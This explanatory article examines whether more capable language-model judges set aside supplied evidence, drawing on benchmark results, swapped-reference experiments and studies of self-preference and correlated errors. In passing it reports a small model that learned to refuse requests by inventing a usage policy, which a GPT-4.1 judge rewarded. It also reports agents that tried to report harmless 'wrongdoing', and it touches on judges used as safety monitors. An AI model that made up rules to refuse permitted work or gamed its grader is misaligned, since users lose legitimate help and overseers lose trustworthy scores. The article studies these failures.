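# Do more capable language-model judges set aside the evidence they are given?

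## What the claim says and what "faithful" means for a model that judges

A model judge is a language model that grades, compares or decides. It receives a case, some evidence and a standard, and returns a verdict, usually with reasons. Developers use model judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because simpler programs that only match words can't properly grade the free-form answers that language models write. According to an informal claim, larger or more capable judges follow the supplied evidence less closely. They reason from the evidence, or go beyond it, to a general principle, and base the verdict on that principle. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what counts as following the evidence, and on whether the judge should have followed it in the case at hand.

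### What a judge receives and returns

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats for judging. In pointwise scoring, the judge reads one response and gives it a mark, such as 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it reads two responses and picks the better one. In reference-guided scoring, it also gets a reference answer to mark against, which helps most on factual tasks where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. The pairwise format is the best studied, but RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* notes that it has limited use where there is no second response or where grading requires a finer scale than better and worse.

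Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, write the reference-guided format as a function, v = LLM(q, r, c), where the model takes a question q, a reference answer r and a candidate answer c, and returns a verdict v. The supplied evidence here is r. In other tasks it is a set of documents, a transcript or some past cases. Stored knowledge is what the model learned in training. Researchers call it parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

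Supplied evidence can make a small judge much more accurate. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that a small judge, Kev-4B, picked the right answer in 66.6% of pairs on the JudgeBench benchmark, compared with 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning on. When given a reference answer, Kev-4B reached 88.0%. The reference helped only where a question had a single correct answer. On a test of precise instruction-following, accuracy was 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

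Benchmarks are the most familiar use of model judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had thirteen judges mark nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. The judges were given a reference for each question and gave a one-word verdict, "correct" or "incorrect". People agree almost perfectly on this task. The best judge, Llama-3 70B, fell 8 points short of the human level on a 100-point measure of agreement that corrects for chance, and many judges sometimes marked an answer incorrect when it matched the reference word for word.

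When no program can check a model's output, as with creative writing, a judge's score serves as the training reward, and the model learns whatever earns a high score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, describe a small model that learned to refuse the user's request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add a note declaring the refusal appropriate. On a public creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 was given the user's request every time and still preferred these responses to the baseline model's in about 90% of comparisons.

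Safety researchers use judges to review more transcripts than people could read. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, an "auditor" model holds long simulated conversations with the model under test, and a judge then scores each transcript. According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. The tool's documentation, Petri's *Scorer*, lists 36 default dimensions, including whether the model deceived its user unprompted. The judge scores each dimension from 1 to 10, writes a summary and a justification, and quotes passages from the transcript. The documentation advises users who write their own dimensions to check a sample of scores by hand, since a judge may interpret a criterion differently from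 the person who wrote it.

### The claim in one invented case

Suppose a user pastes a loan agreement into a chat and asks what it costs to repay early. The agreement sets the fee at 3%, but the assistant answers 1%. A judge receives the whole transcript, including the agreement, and is asked whether the assistant gave the user false information. The judge answers no, and its stated reason is that the assistant is generally honest.

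The reason may well be true in general, but it has no bearing on whether 1% equals 3%. A much weaker judge might compare the two numbers and get the case right. The claim predicts that verdicts based on reasons like this one become more common as judges become stronger.

The prediction is an informal observation with no known author, and no published study has tested it directly. Two practitioners' anecdotes conflict, and neither deserves much weight. In *Smaller is Better*, the developer proximal reports expecting a model with 30 billion parameters to be the better judge for a benchmark called Oolong but ending up preferring one with 7 billion. A single pair of models can't show that size was the cause. johnsonjamesk reports the opposite in *The judge gets flattered first*, where judges scored job simulations in which an AI played an angry client. In one transcript, the client named both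 the problem and the remedy, and the candidate merely agreed. A fast, cheap judge scored that candidate almost as high as one who had worked the problem out, while frontier reasoning models mostly discounted the client's help.

The bad verdict in the loan case could come about in several ways, and the words "generally honest" could appear in all of them.

In an override, the judge registers the evidence and rules against it. For example, it might write that the agreement gives 3% and the assistant gave 1%, but that this assistant is generally honest, so some other clause probably applies. In a misreading, the judge never registers the 3%. It might take a figure of 1% from the neighbouring clause on late payments, find no discrepancy, and add a remark about honesty. In a rationalisation, the stated reasons support the verdict but did not produce it. For example, the length and assured tone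 of the assistant's reply might have swayed the judge, which added the sentence about honesty afterwards. A rationalisation can occur with either an override or a misreading.

The claim is about overrides. A researcher can distinguish an override from a misreading by asking the same judge, in a fresh conversation, what fee the agreement sets. Xu (2026) used a similar check in *Cherry-pick Override* with judges that had ruled one way on mixed evidence. If the judge answers 3%, it could read the clause, and a misreading becomes the less likely explanation.

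Real verdicts can mix these faults. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, a 2026 paper, gave reasoning models mathematical solutions with a correct final answer and a trivially flawed step. Frontier models scored as low as 48% at grading these solutions, although they could solve the problems almost perfectly. They often worked out the answer and looked for it in the solution instead of checking each step. They also made up justifications even after noticing that a step was odd.

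### Faithful verdicts and faithful explanations

Verdict faithfulness is how far the verdict depends on the supplied evidence in the way the task requires. Changing the evidence tests this. If the assistant's answer changes to 3% and nothing else does, the loan judge's verdict should change from "false" to "not false". If only the assistant's name changes, the verdict should stay the same. johnsonjamesk proposes the same check for job simulations, by keeping the candidate's words, removing the coaching from the client's, and grading again.

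Explanation faithfulness is how far the stated reasons describe what produced the verdict. The explanation alone can't show this, because the reasoning text a model generates isn't necessarily faithful to what goes on inside it, as one researcher told Quanta Magazine (2026). Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore measure faithfulness by how well an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Someone who reads "the assistant is generally honest" would expect the loan judge to pass the same assistant when it gives a different false figure, and to be harder on an assistant with a bad record. If the judge does neither, the explanation didn't help predict its verdicts.

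*The Silent Judge*, by Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani, requires both properties of a faithful judge, which must base its verdict solely on the quality of the response and openly acknowledge what shaped the decision. A judge can meet one requirement without the other. It might fail the assistant because of the 3% clause and then write that the assistant's tone was evasive, in which case the verdict is faithful but the explanation isn't. In the override, the judge passed the assistant because of the assistant's general honesty and gave exactly that reason. Read literally, then, the claim describes a judge with an accurate explanation and an unfaithful verdict, and a study that looks only at explanations could rate such a judge as fully faithful.

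Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) observe in *Faithful or Fabricated?* that earlier work on judges' biases concentrated on outcomes and paid little attention to explanations. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that judges can reach correct verdicts for incorrect reasons, so accuracy alone doesn't show that a judge's reasoning is sound.

*Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks it covered. This result is easy to mistake for the claim. The experimenters altered a model's written step-by-step reasoning, for instance by inserting mistakes, and checked whether the final answer changed. This measures how much the answer depends on the model's own written steps, not on evidence that someone else supplied. A fairly innocent reason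 for the trend is that a larger model can often answer without the steps, so corrupting them makes less difference.

### What "more capable" can mean

Capability here means general strength at tasks. A judge can be more capable because it has more parameters, belongs to a later generation, or reasons for longer before answering. People who informally call judges "bigger" or "smarter" tend not to distinguish these reasons, but a result about one may not hold for the others.

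The judges that Thakur and colleagues chose included Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 at 8 and 70 billion. This range allows size and generation to be studied separately, because the smallest and largest Llama-2 differ mainly in size, while Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B differ mainly in generation. Reasoning effort can vary within a single model. *SLMJury* (2026) tested the same judges with budgets of 10 and 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and found that the longer budget could help a judge in one domain and hurt it in another. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which has models decide legal disputes, varies size and reasoning setting separately across 20 configurations.

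If stronger judges do set evidence aside more often, possible causes include sycophancy, overreasoning and abstraction. Sycophancy means shifting the verdict towards what a person or other party appears to want, as when the loan judge passes the assistant because the prompt hints that its developer hopes for a clean result. Overreasoning means that longer reasoning makes the verdict worse, as when the judge notes the mismatch but several paragraphs later invents a clause that excuses it. Abstraction means deciding by a general rule instead of the particulars of the case, and "the assistant is generally honest" appears to be an example. Anthropic saw something similar in models acting as agents rather than judges. Some tried to report corporate "wrongdoing" that was explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean, which suggested that familiar story patterns were influencing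 them more than any harm in the case.

### When a judge should set evidence aside

Some tasks make the evidence authoritative. If a judge is told to grade against a reference, "correct" means "agrees with the reference", and overriding the reference is an error even when the judge is factually right. Lee and colleagues, whose experiments swap in references that contradict the judge's stored knowledge, give a practical reason for this rule: facts change over time and vary between regions, so the reference may be right where that knowledge is out of date. References can also contain mistakes, but if a judge quietly corrects them, the person reading the scores no longer knows what they measure. A judge that can flag a doubtful reference should do so and still grade as instructed.

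Xu treats verdict labels similarly, and counts a ruling as an error only relative to what the task authorises. When the evidence is mixed, a judge that chooses "supports" or "refutes" makes an error if "conflicting" was also an allowed answer, but not if those two were the only options.

Other evidence is only a clue. Take the agreement out of the loan case, so that the judge sees the assistant's answer of 1% and the user's reply that this looks wrong. Suppose that 1 answer in 100 from this assistant is false, which makes the prior odds of falsehood 1 to 99. Suppose also that users object ten times as often to a false answer as to a true one. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

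posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false) = 1/99 × 10 = 10/99

Here "the claim" is that the answer was false. Odds of 10 to 99 give it a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. Counting gives the same result. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are false, and users object to half of the false answers and one in twenty of the true ones. They then raise 50 justified objections and 495 mistaken ones, so 50 out of 545 are justified. A judge that must answer yes or no should answer no, and "the assistant is generally honest" is now a good reason, because it expresses the prior odds.

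By Bayes' rule, the objection raises the probability from 1% to 9%, so a judge that ignored it and stayed at 1% would be making a mistake. The mistake can't be seen in a single yes-or-no verdict, because a judge at 1% and a judge at 9% both answer no. The difference shows only if the judge has to state a probability, or over many cases with evidence of varying strength.

Restoring the agreement to the transcript changes the result, because true answers almost never contradict the contract they describe. If such a contradiction is, say, 10,000 times more likely when the answer is false, the odds that the answer is false become 10,000 to 99, or about 99%, and the assistant's good record hardly matters. At these prior odds, "yes" is the better answer only if the evidence is more than 99 times more likely when the answer is false. An objection from the user falls well short of that threshold,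 but the text of the agreement easily exceeds it.

A stronger judge often has better priors because it knows more, so it may depart from weak clues more often than a weaker judge and be right to do so. Counting departures alone would therefore treat this improvement as a fault.

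## Benchmarks that compare weaker and stronger judges

Benchmarks with known correct verdicts avoid part of this problem, because a judge that sets aside the evidence loses marks only if its verdict is wrong. Stronger judges score higher on most of these benchmarks, which counts against the claim that more capable judges generally set aside the evidence. The improvement is uneven, though, and one result, on judges that compare their own wrong answers with better ones, gives the claim some support.

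### Judging against a supplied context

Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, built ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of responses that a judge must compare in the light of a supplied context. The context is either material that a search system retrieved for a question or a document to summarise. One response can be more thorough and the other more accurate, so the benchmark fixes an order of criteria. The judge moves down the list only when the responses are level so far:

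1. Refusal. If one response answers and the other says the context doesn't contain the answer, the judge should prefer whichever is right about the context.
2. Faithfulness. If both answer, the better one is the one whose facts the context supports.
3. Completeness. If both are equally faithful, the better one covers more of the essential information.
4. Conciseness. If both are equally complete, the better one leaves out what nobody asked for.

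In one faithfulness item, a user asks who has the first pick in the NBA draft, and the context describes the 2015 draft, in which the Minnesota Timberwolves picked first. One response adds that the Los Angeles Lakers had the second pick, which gave them the first pick in 2018. The context doesn't support this, so that response should lose. The Lakers did pick second in 2015, so a judge that checked the sentence against memory might accept that part.

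Each judge was given every pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and got credit only if it picked the better response both times. Random guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored highest of the 20 judges, at 55.3%, ahead of o3-mini (52.6%) and DeepSeek-R1 (51.9%). The table compares smaller and larger models from the same family. SFRJudge, Skywork and Prometheus-2 are models trained specifically to judge.

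| Judges (smaller → larger) | All criteria | Faithfulness, questions | Refusal, answer in context | Refusal, answer not in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8B → 70B | 29.7 → 43.4 | 34.8 → 58.0 | 28.0 → 59.6 | 43.2 → 48.0 |
| SFRJudge, 8B → 70B | 39.3 → 51.4 | 40.4 → 60.8 | 70.8 → 87.6 | 22.0 → 32.4 |
| Skywork, 8B → 70B | 32.4 → 39.6 | 38.8 → 48.0 | 60.8 → 82.4 | 12.0 → 11.2 |
| Prometheus-2, 7B → 8x7B | 27.3 → 24.1 | 27.2 → 22.4 | 12.4 → 22.0 | 44.0 → 29.6 |
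| GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o | 38.8 → 45.8 | 45.6 → 68.0 | 71.2 → 64.0 | 22.8 → 52.0 |

Larger judges did better overall in four of the five families, and the gains on faithfulness were mostly bigger than the average gain. In the fifth family, Prometheus-2, the larger judge did worse. A 12-billion-parameter SFRJudge (38.8%) also scored slightly below the 8-billion-parameter one.

The last column is the most relevant to the claim. In those items the context doesn't answer the question, one response admits this, and the other invents an answer. A judge that picks the invented answer has, in effect, set the context aside. Llama-3.1, SFRJudge and GPT-4o did this less often at the larger size, Skywork about as often, and Prometheus-2 more often. The Skywork judges may tend to prefer whichever response contains an answer. A judge that always did so would score 100 in one refusal column and 0 in the other,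 and the larger Skywork judge is closer to that pattern than the smaller one. Xu and colleagues suspect a general bias towards substantive responses, which training a model to judge may make worse. Llama-3.1-70B, which had no such training, scored 48.0%, compared with 11.2% for Skywork-70B.

The judges sometimes reached the correct verdict for the wrong reason. GPT-4o checked the explanations of six judges, and accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on average when correct verdicts based on the wrong criterion no longer counted. Most of the drop was in completeness and conciseness. On refusal and faithfulness, where the context matters most, the judges generally cited the right criterion. This check assumes that the explanations reflected how the judges reached their verdicts.

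Comparing a response with a context also does not seem to need much general capability. MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model built only to detect unsupported statements, scored 83.2% on faithfulness in question answering, compared with 84.4% for o1. On summaries, it scored 70.4%, compared with 59.2% for o1.

### Finding a planted fault

The contexts in ContextualJudgeBench average about 1,000 tokens. A judge has far more to read when it reviews a research agent, a model that searches for sources over many steps and then writes a report. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested judges on this material in *Time to REFLECT*. They took recordings of agents at work, had a language model insert a single fault at one point, and asked two annotators to confirm that the fault was there and that the original lacked it. This gave 140 pairs with a fault in the agent's reasoning, 132 in its use of tools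 such as web search, and 200 in the final report.

Fourteen judges scored the original and the damaged version separately. The best overall results were 45.7% for reasoning, by GPT-OSS-120B, and 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for report quality, both by GPT-5.3-Codex. The smallest judges did very badly, and larger ones were better on the whole, but accuracy didn't rise steadily with size. Within the Qwen3 family, accuracy on reasoning was 0.7% at 8 billion parameters, 0.0% at 32 billion and 25.0% at 235 billion. On reports, the same three judges scored 14.5%, 39.5% and 27.0%. GPT-5-mini beat GPT-5.4 on reports, 43.5% to 38.0%.

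Groundedness errors were among the hardest to detect. These are cases where the agent states something that no retrieved source supports, or cites a source that doesn't support the statement. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, catching 51.9% of them, while four of the six open-weight judges caught under 4%. GPT-5.4 caught 37.0%, although it caught 90.9% of the cases in which the agent had chosen the wrong tool (a rough figure, since there were only 11). Finding a groundedness error requires checking a statement against supplied text, which is close to what stronger judges are claimed to neglect, but these results show no sign of stronger judges doing worse at it.

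A judge was correct only if it gave the original a strictly higher score. Ties counted as failures, which makes all these numbers look worse than a reader might expect. A judge that never gave ties and picked a version at random would get about 50%, so Qwen3-32B's 0.0% on reasoning most likely means that it gave the two versions the same score nearly every time.

*Time to REFLECT* includes a comparison that suggests the judges missed the faults rather than saw and excused them. When judges rated a single step of the agent's reasoning, together with the steps before it, instead of the whole recording, GPT-5.4 rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24.1% to 55.4%, and Qwen3-32B from 0.0% to 21.4%. If the judges had been excusing such faults on principle, making the faults easier to see should have made little difference. However, the two conditions also used different scoring questions,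 which may explain part of the rise.

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, planted faults in mathematical solutions, where a judge can check each step against the earlier ones. They took 450 solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, then used a language model to rewrite one step near the middle so that it no longer followed. Some rewrites swapped numbers, such as changing "5! = 120" to "4! = 24". The new statement is true, so a judge relying on general knowledge might well accept it, even though it no longer fits the solution. OpenAI's o4-mini caught 93.1% of the number swaps, though not all of them replaced one true statement with another.

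The judges did well when shown the earlier steps and asked whether the next one followed. GPT-4.1 caught 82.7% of the corrupted steps, o4-mini 92.0% and DeepSeek-V3.1 94.7%. DeepSeek-V3.1 also rejected 29.6% of the correct steps, about three times as many as the others, so its lead partly reflects a tendency to reject steps in general. When shown the whole solution, the judges found the exact corrupted step only 56% to 68% of the time, and they reported errors in 40% to 55% of flawless solutions. They also penalized missing steps too little. After Mittal and Arike removed 70% of the middle steps, the judges' average completeness scores were still around 3 out of 4, compared with 2.17 from GPT-4.1 when it had access to the full original.

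When o4-mini caught a corrupted step, it explained that the step "does not follow" or "contradicts prior context", but when it accepted one, it wrote that the step "directly follows" or was "a valid next step". Mittal and Arike take this to mean that the judge relied on plausibility and didn't verify the step. If o4-mini had noticed the contradiction and accepted the step anyway, it would have written something like "this contradicts step 4, but the method is sound". As far as the wording can be trusted, o4-mini misread these steps and didn't knowingly override the evidence. The accepted steps also contained fewer mathematical symbols and more procedural words such as "let" and "substitute", which gave the judge less to check.

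C2-Faith tests only three judges, from two developers, and they don't form a series from weaker to stronger. It shows how judges fail to register evidence, but provides little information about whether capability changes this.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

In all of these tests the judge has something external to check against. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead tested eleven judges without a reference. Each judge compared its own answer to a question with another model's, without knowing which was which. The questions covered mathematics (MATH500), general knowledge (MMLU) and programming (MBPP+), so the experimenters could establish independently which answer was right.

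Models that answered the questions better also judged the answers better. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 in general knowledge and 0.90 in programming. Strong models picked their own answers more often than weak models did, but mostly because those answers were right.

The pattern changes when the judge's own answer is wrong and the other model's is right. For these cases Chen and colleagues calculate a "harmful self-preference propensity":

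propensity = times the judge picks its own wrong answer ÷ times its own answer is wrong and the other is right

On the mathematics problems, the two model families with the widest range of sizes gave these results:

| Judge | Judging accuracy | Picks its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.1% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90.6% | 71.0% |
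| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.4% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.0% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.9% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.2% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.2% | 34.3% |

In the Qwen family, the most accurate judge was also the most likely to stick to its own mistake, while the Llama judges hardly changed. On general knowledge, both families got worse with size, and Llama's rate rose from 30.1% at 3 billion parameters to 73.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. In programming the trend was weaker, and Llama-3.3-70B was back at 44.1%, about the same as the 3-billion model. The 86.2% figure also calls for some caution because it averages the rates for seven opponents, five of which are exactly 100%. A model that rarely errs leaves few cases to count, so some of those rates probably depend on a handful of questions.

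Both columns can rise together because a strong judge has fewer wrong answers of its own to pick. Suppose that, in 100 questions where exactly one of the two answers is right, a weak judge's own answer is the wrong one in 60 and a strong judge's in 5. At the rates for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-72B, the weak judge picks its own wrong answer about 34 times and the strong judge about 4 times. The strong judge is much more reliable overall, even though it is much less likely to choose the other answer when its own is wrong.

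This result resembles the claim more than any other in these benchmarks, but here the judge is grading the other model's answer, not being told to follow it as evidence. Chen and colleagues describe the pattern as overconfidence, but the data also fit a fairly innocent explanation. A weak model makes many careless mistakes that it can recognise on a second look, whereas a strong model's remaining mistakes are more likely to come from a misconception that it still holds when it judges. The judges also gave their verdict as a single letter with no reasoning first, and written reasoning reduced the effect.

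Using a different strong model as the judge may not remove the problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the errors of 130 models and found that more capable models, even from different developers, make more similar mistakes. The comparison has to allow for chance, because two accurate models agree often simply by being right. In the simpler measure on which theirs builds,

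similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

where "agreement" means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this by treating two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities that each model assigns to the options.

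They also had nine judges mark free-form answers from 39 models without a reference answer, and every judge favoured models that made mistakes like its own. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). After adjusting for accuracy, this favouritism was generally weaker in larger judges. The correlation between the score a judge gave a model and the similarity of their mistakes fell from 0.60 to 0.42 between the smallest and largest Qwen judges, and from 0.65 to 0.45 between Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. It did not change between the two Gemma judges.

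A larger judge's scores depend more on whether the answer is right, but its errors are more likely to be shared by other strong models. Agreement among several strong judges is therefore weaker support for a verdict than it appears, particularly when they have no reference answer.

### How much of the context a judge uses

Accuracy is only an indirect sign of whether a judge used the evidence. *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) instead measured attention, the weights that control how much each part of the input contributes as a model processes text. Two models each answered questions from a passage and then judged their own answers against the same passage. While judging, they gave the passage a third to a fifth as much attention as while answering, and gave the answer being judged very little. On three of the four question sets, they were also less accurate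 as judges than as answerers.

Two models are too few to show how attention to the evidence changes with capability. Low attention is also ambiguous, because a judge may need only one sentence of the passage to check an answer. Attention weights alone don't show whether changing that sentence would change the verdict.

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what the judge could see. Across seven benchmarks and three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold, access to the source material mattered more than the choice of judge. About a tenth of the source provided almost all of the benefit, so a judge might attend to little of it simply because it doesn't need the rest. On instruction-following and question answering, answers ended up worse than before any revision when a system revised them using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the material they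 had to respect. Judges' reports therefore do depend on supplied evidence, and paying for a more expensive judge doesn't make up for its absence. But an average over judges can't show whether the expensive judges relied on the evidence less than the cheap ones.

A model's general strength is an imperfect guide to its strength as a judge. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) notes that earlier studies disagreed about how closely answering and judging ability are related. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) found the two only weakly aligned for pragmatics, the use of language that suits its situation, where many models judged much better than they wrote. Bandyopadhyay found the reverse on most of the passage-based questions.

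### What an average score hides

These benchmarks don't properly test whether more capable judges set aside evidence more often, because their average scores combine errors from misreading the evidence with errors from setting it aside. Stronger models should misread less, so their average scores can easily improve even if they set evidence aside more often.

The rise would also be hard to see because it could occur only when the evidence contradicts the judge's stored knowledge, which gives the judge a reason to override it. ContextualJudgeBench, REFLECT and C2-Faith are not designed to create such conflicts. More than two fifths of the items in ContextualJudgeBench use contexts from Wikipedia or news. Models learn from a lot of such text, so what they remember will often agree with the context. A judge that ignored the context could then reach the right verdict from memory, and the benchmark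 would count the verdict as correct.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 cases, and the evidence contradicts the judge's stored knowledge in 20 of them. A weak judge misreads 300 cases and overrides the evidence in 2 of the 20. A strong judge misreads 100 and overrides the evidence in 12 of the 20. If these errors don't overlap, the weak judge's accuracy is 69.8% and the strong judge's is 88.8%. The strong judge scores 19 points higher even though it overrides the evidence in 60% of the contradictory cases, compared with 10% for the weak judge.

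Without any overrides, the strong judge would have scored 90.0%, so overrides lowered its score by 1.2 points. That is less than the margin of error, which is about 2 points either way for a score near 89% on 1,000 cases. A larger benchmark would shrink the margin but wouldn't separate the two kinds of error. That requires checking, in each case, whether the judge registered the evidence.

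## Experiments in which the supplied answer contradicts what the judge knows

Lee and colleagues gave thirteen judges false reference answers that contradicted the judges' stored knowledge, asked them to grade against those answers, and checked whether their verdicts followed them. Most judges graded badly against the false references, although they graded almost perfectly when the reference was true. The judges that did best were among the most capable, which counts against the claim that more capable judges set aside the evidence they are given.

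### How the swapped references work

Lee and colleagues took their questions from four existing sets: 1,000 each from NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google), PopQA (facts about famous and obscure people and things) and SciQ (school science), and 452 from FreshQA (facts that change at different speeds).

Each question had its original reference and a false one. For a random swap, the experimenters used the answer to another question in the same set, matching only its type, such as a number for a number or a person for a person. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that someone might believe, such as that Iceland is made of "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes". The experimenters kept a plausible swap only if none of the thirteen judges thought it was the right answer.

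GPT-4o then turned each reference into a full sentence, and the judges graded these sentences. Every question therefore gave four cases. For the number of University of California schools, where a random swap replaced 10 with 126, they were:

| Reference | Candidate answer | Verdict the task requires |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | There are 10 | Correct |
| 10 | There are 126 | Incorrect |
| 126 | There are 126 | Correct |
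| 126 | There are 10 | Incorrect |

The judge only has to see whether the two answers agree, which is about as easy as grading gets. The main measure is the accuracy gap:

accuracy gap = accuracy with the original reference − accuracy with the swapped reference

On NQ-Open with the original references, Qwen-3-30B accepted 98.9% of the candidates that matched the reference and rejected 98.1% of those that didn't, for an accuracy of 98.5%. With random swaps, it still rejected 88.7% of the candidates that disagreed with the reference, but it accepted only 50.6% of those that agreed. Its accuracy fell by about 29 points, to 69.7%.

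A judge that graded purely from memory would score 0% with swapped references, because it would pass every true answer and fail every false one. A judge that rejected everything would score 50%. Qwen-3-30B was therefore still using the reference much of the time.

### Size, generation and reasoning

Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists as models get larger. Their random-swap results support that conclusion for parameter count, but not for capability in general. The table gives the accuracy gap in percentage points. The "think" models are versions of Qwen-3 that reason at length before answering.

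| Judge | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 48.0 | 19.5 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.6 | 41.1 | 13.6 | 23.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.7 | 42.3 | 15.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 30.4 | 49.3 | 11.2 | 24.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 24.2 | 57.6 | 7.3 | 16.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 11.9 | 23.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
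| Qwen-3-4B-think | 14.6 | 40.0 | 3.4 | 10.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 24.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

Size alone has no consistent effect. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the gap grows steadily with judge size on SciQ but shrinks steadily on PopQA. Llama-3.1 improves by 3 to 7 points on all four datasets between 8 and 70 billion parameters. Qwen-3 with thinking turned off gets 1 to 5 points worse on all four between 4 and 30 billion. The Qwen-3 comparison is weaker evidence than the model names suggest, because Qwen-3-30B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

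Reasoning makes a much larger difference. The three judges that reason before answering had the three smallest gaps on every question set, and the thinking version of Qwen-3-30B lost 7.2 points on NQ-Open, while the ordinary version lost 28.9. Among the thinking models, the larger one did better on all four sets, the reverse of the result for the ordinary versions.

OpenAI's models improved with each release, but Llama-3.3-70B did worse than Llama-3.1-70B, an earlier model of the same size, on three sets and about equally well on the fourth. GPT-4.1 doesn't reason before answering, so reasoning can't explain its improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4.1 and also reasons before answering, and these results can't separate the effects of those two differences.

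Judges with similar gaps can also make opposite errors. On SciQ with random swaps, GPT-4o rejected 86% of the candidates that matched the false reference but accepted only about 15% of the true answers that contradicted it. Qwen-3-4B-think rejected 7% of the matching candidates and accepted 76% of the true answers. GPT-4o mostly required an answer to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge, while Qwen-3-4B-think mostly accepted an answer that agreed with either. Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B came closest to grading from memory, each rejecting more than half of the matching candidates and accepting more than half of the true answers.

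### Evidence that stored knowledge is the cause

Lee and colleagues tested whether stored knowledge caused the errors by first asking each judge the questions directly. Where a judge's answer differed from the original reference, they used that answer as the swapped reference. This almost eliminated the gap on NQ-Open. They infer that the judges can grade well enough, and that the failures come from conflicts between the reference and the judges' stored knowledge.

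The inference is reasonable, but the result also shows that a conflict isn't always enough to make a judge override the reference. On these questions the original reference contradicts the judge's own answer, so if every contradiction led to an override, accuracy should have been lower with the original reference than with the other one. It was about the same. Perhaps the judge's knowledge was weak on these questions, since it had disagreed with the official answer. Some of the pairs also hardly conflict. For example, GPT-4o answered "secularism" where the reference was "separationism". Judges seem to override a reference when they are confident that it is wrong, not whenever they would have answered differently.

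Two further results fit this reading. Lee and colleagues replaced people's names in the references with the names of either the 50 people in PopQA with the most Wikipedia views or the 50 with the fewest. Every judge had a larger gap with the famous names. A judge probably knows enough about Dwayne Johnson to be sure that he didn't play the Elephant Man, but too little about Jeong Ji-u to rule out a son called Ramkarpal Singh. On FreshQA, the gap was larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which a judge has less reason to be sure of. SciQ's facts are also stable, which may explain why it produced the largest gaps for every judge except GPT-5.

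### What changing the prompt does

Lee and colleagues tried several prompts on GPT-4o. The "direct" prompt told the model to base its verdict solely on the reference. Another included worked examples with swapped references. The chain-of-thought prompt asked for written reasoning before the verdict, and a variant took the majority verdict across several such attempts. The table shows the accuracy gap on two of the question sets.

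| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Direct | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Chain of thought | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 17.8 |
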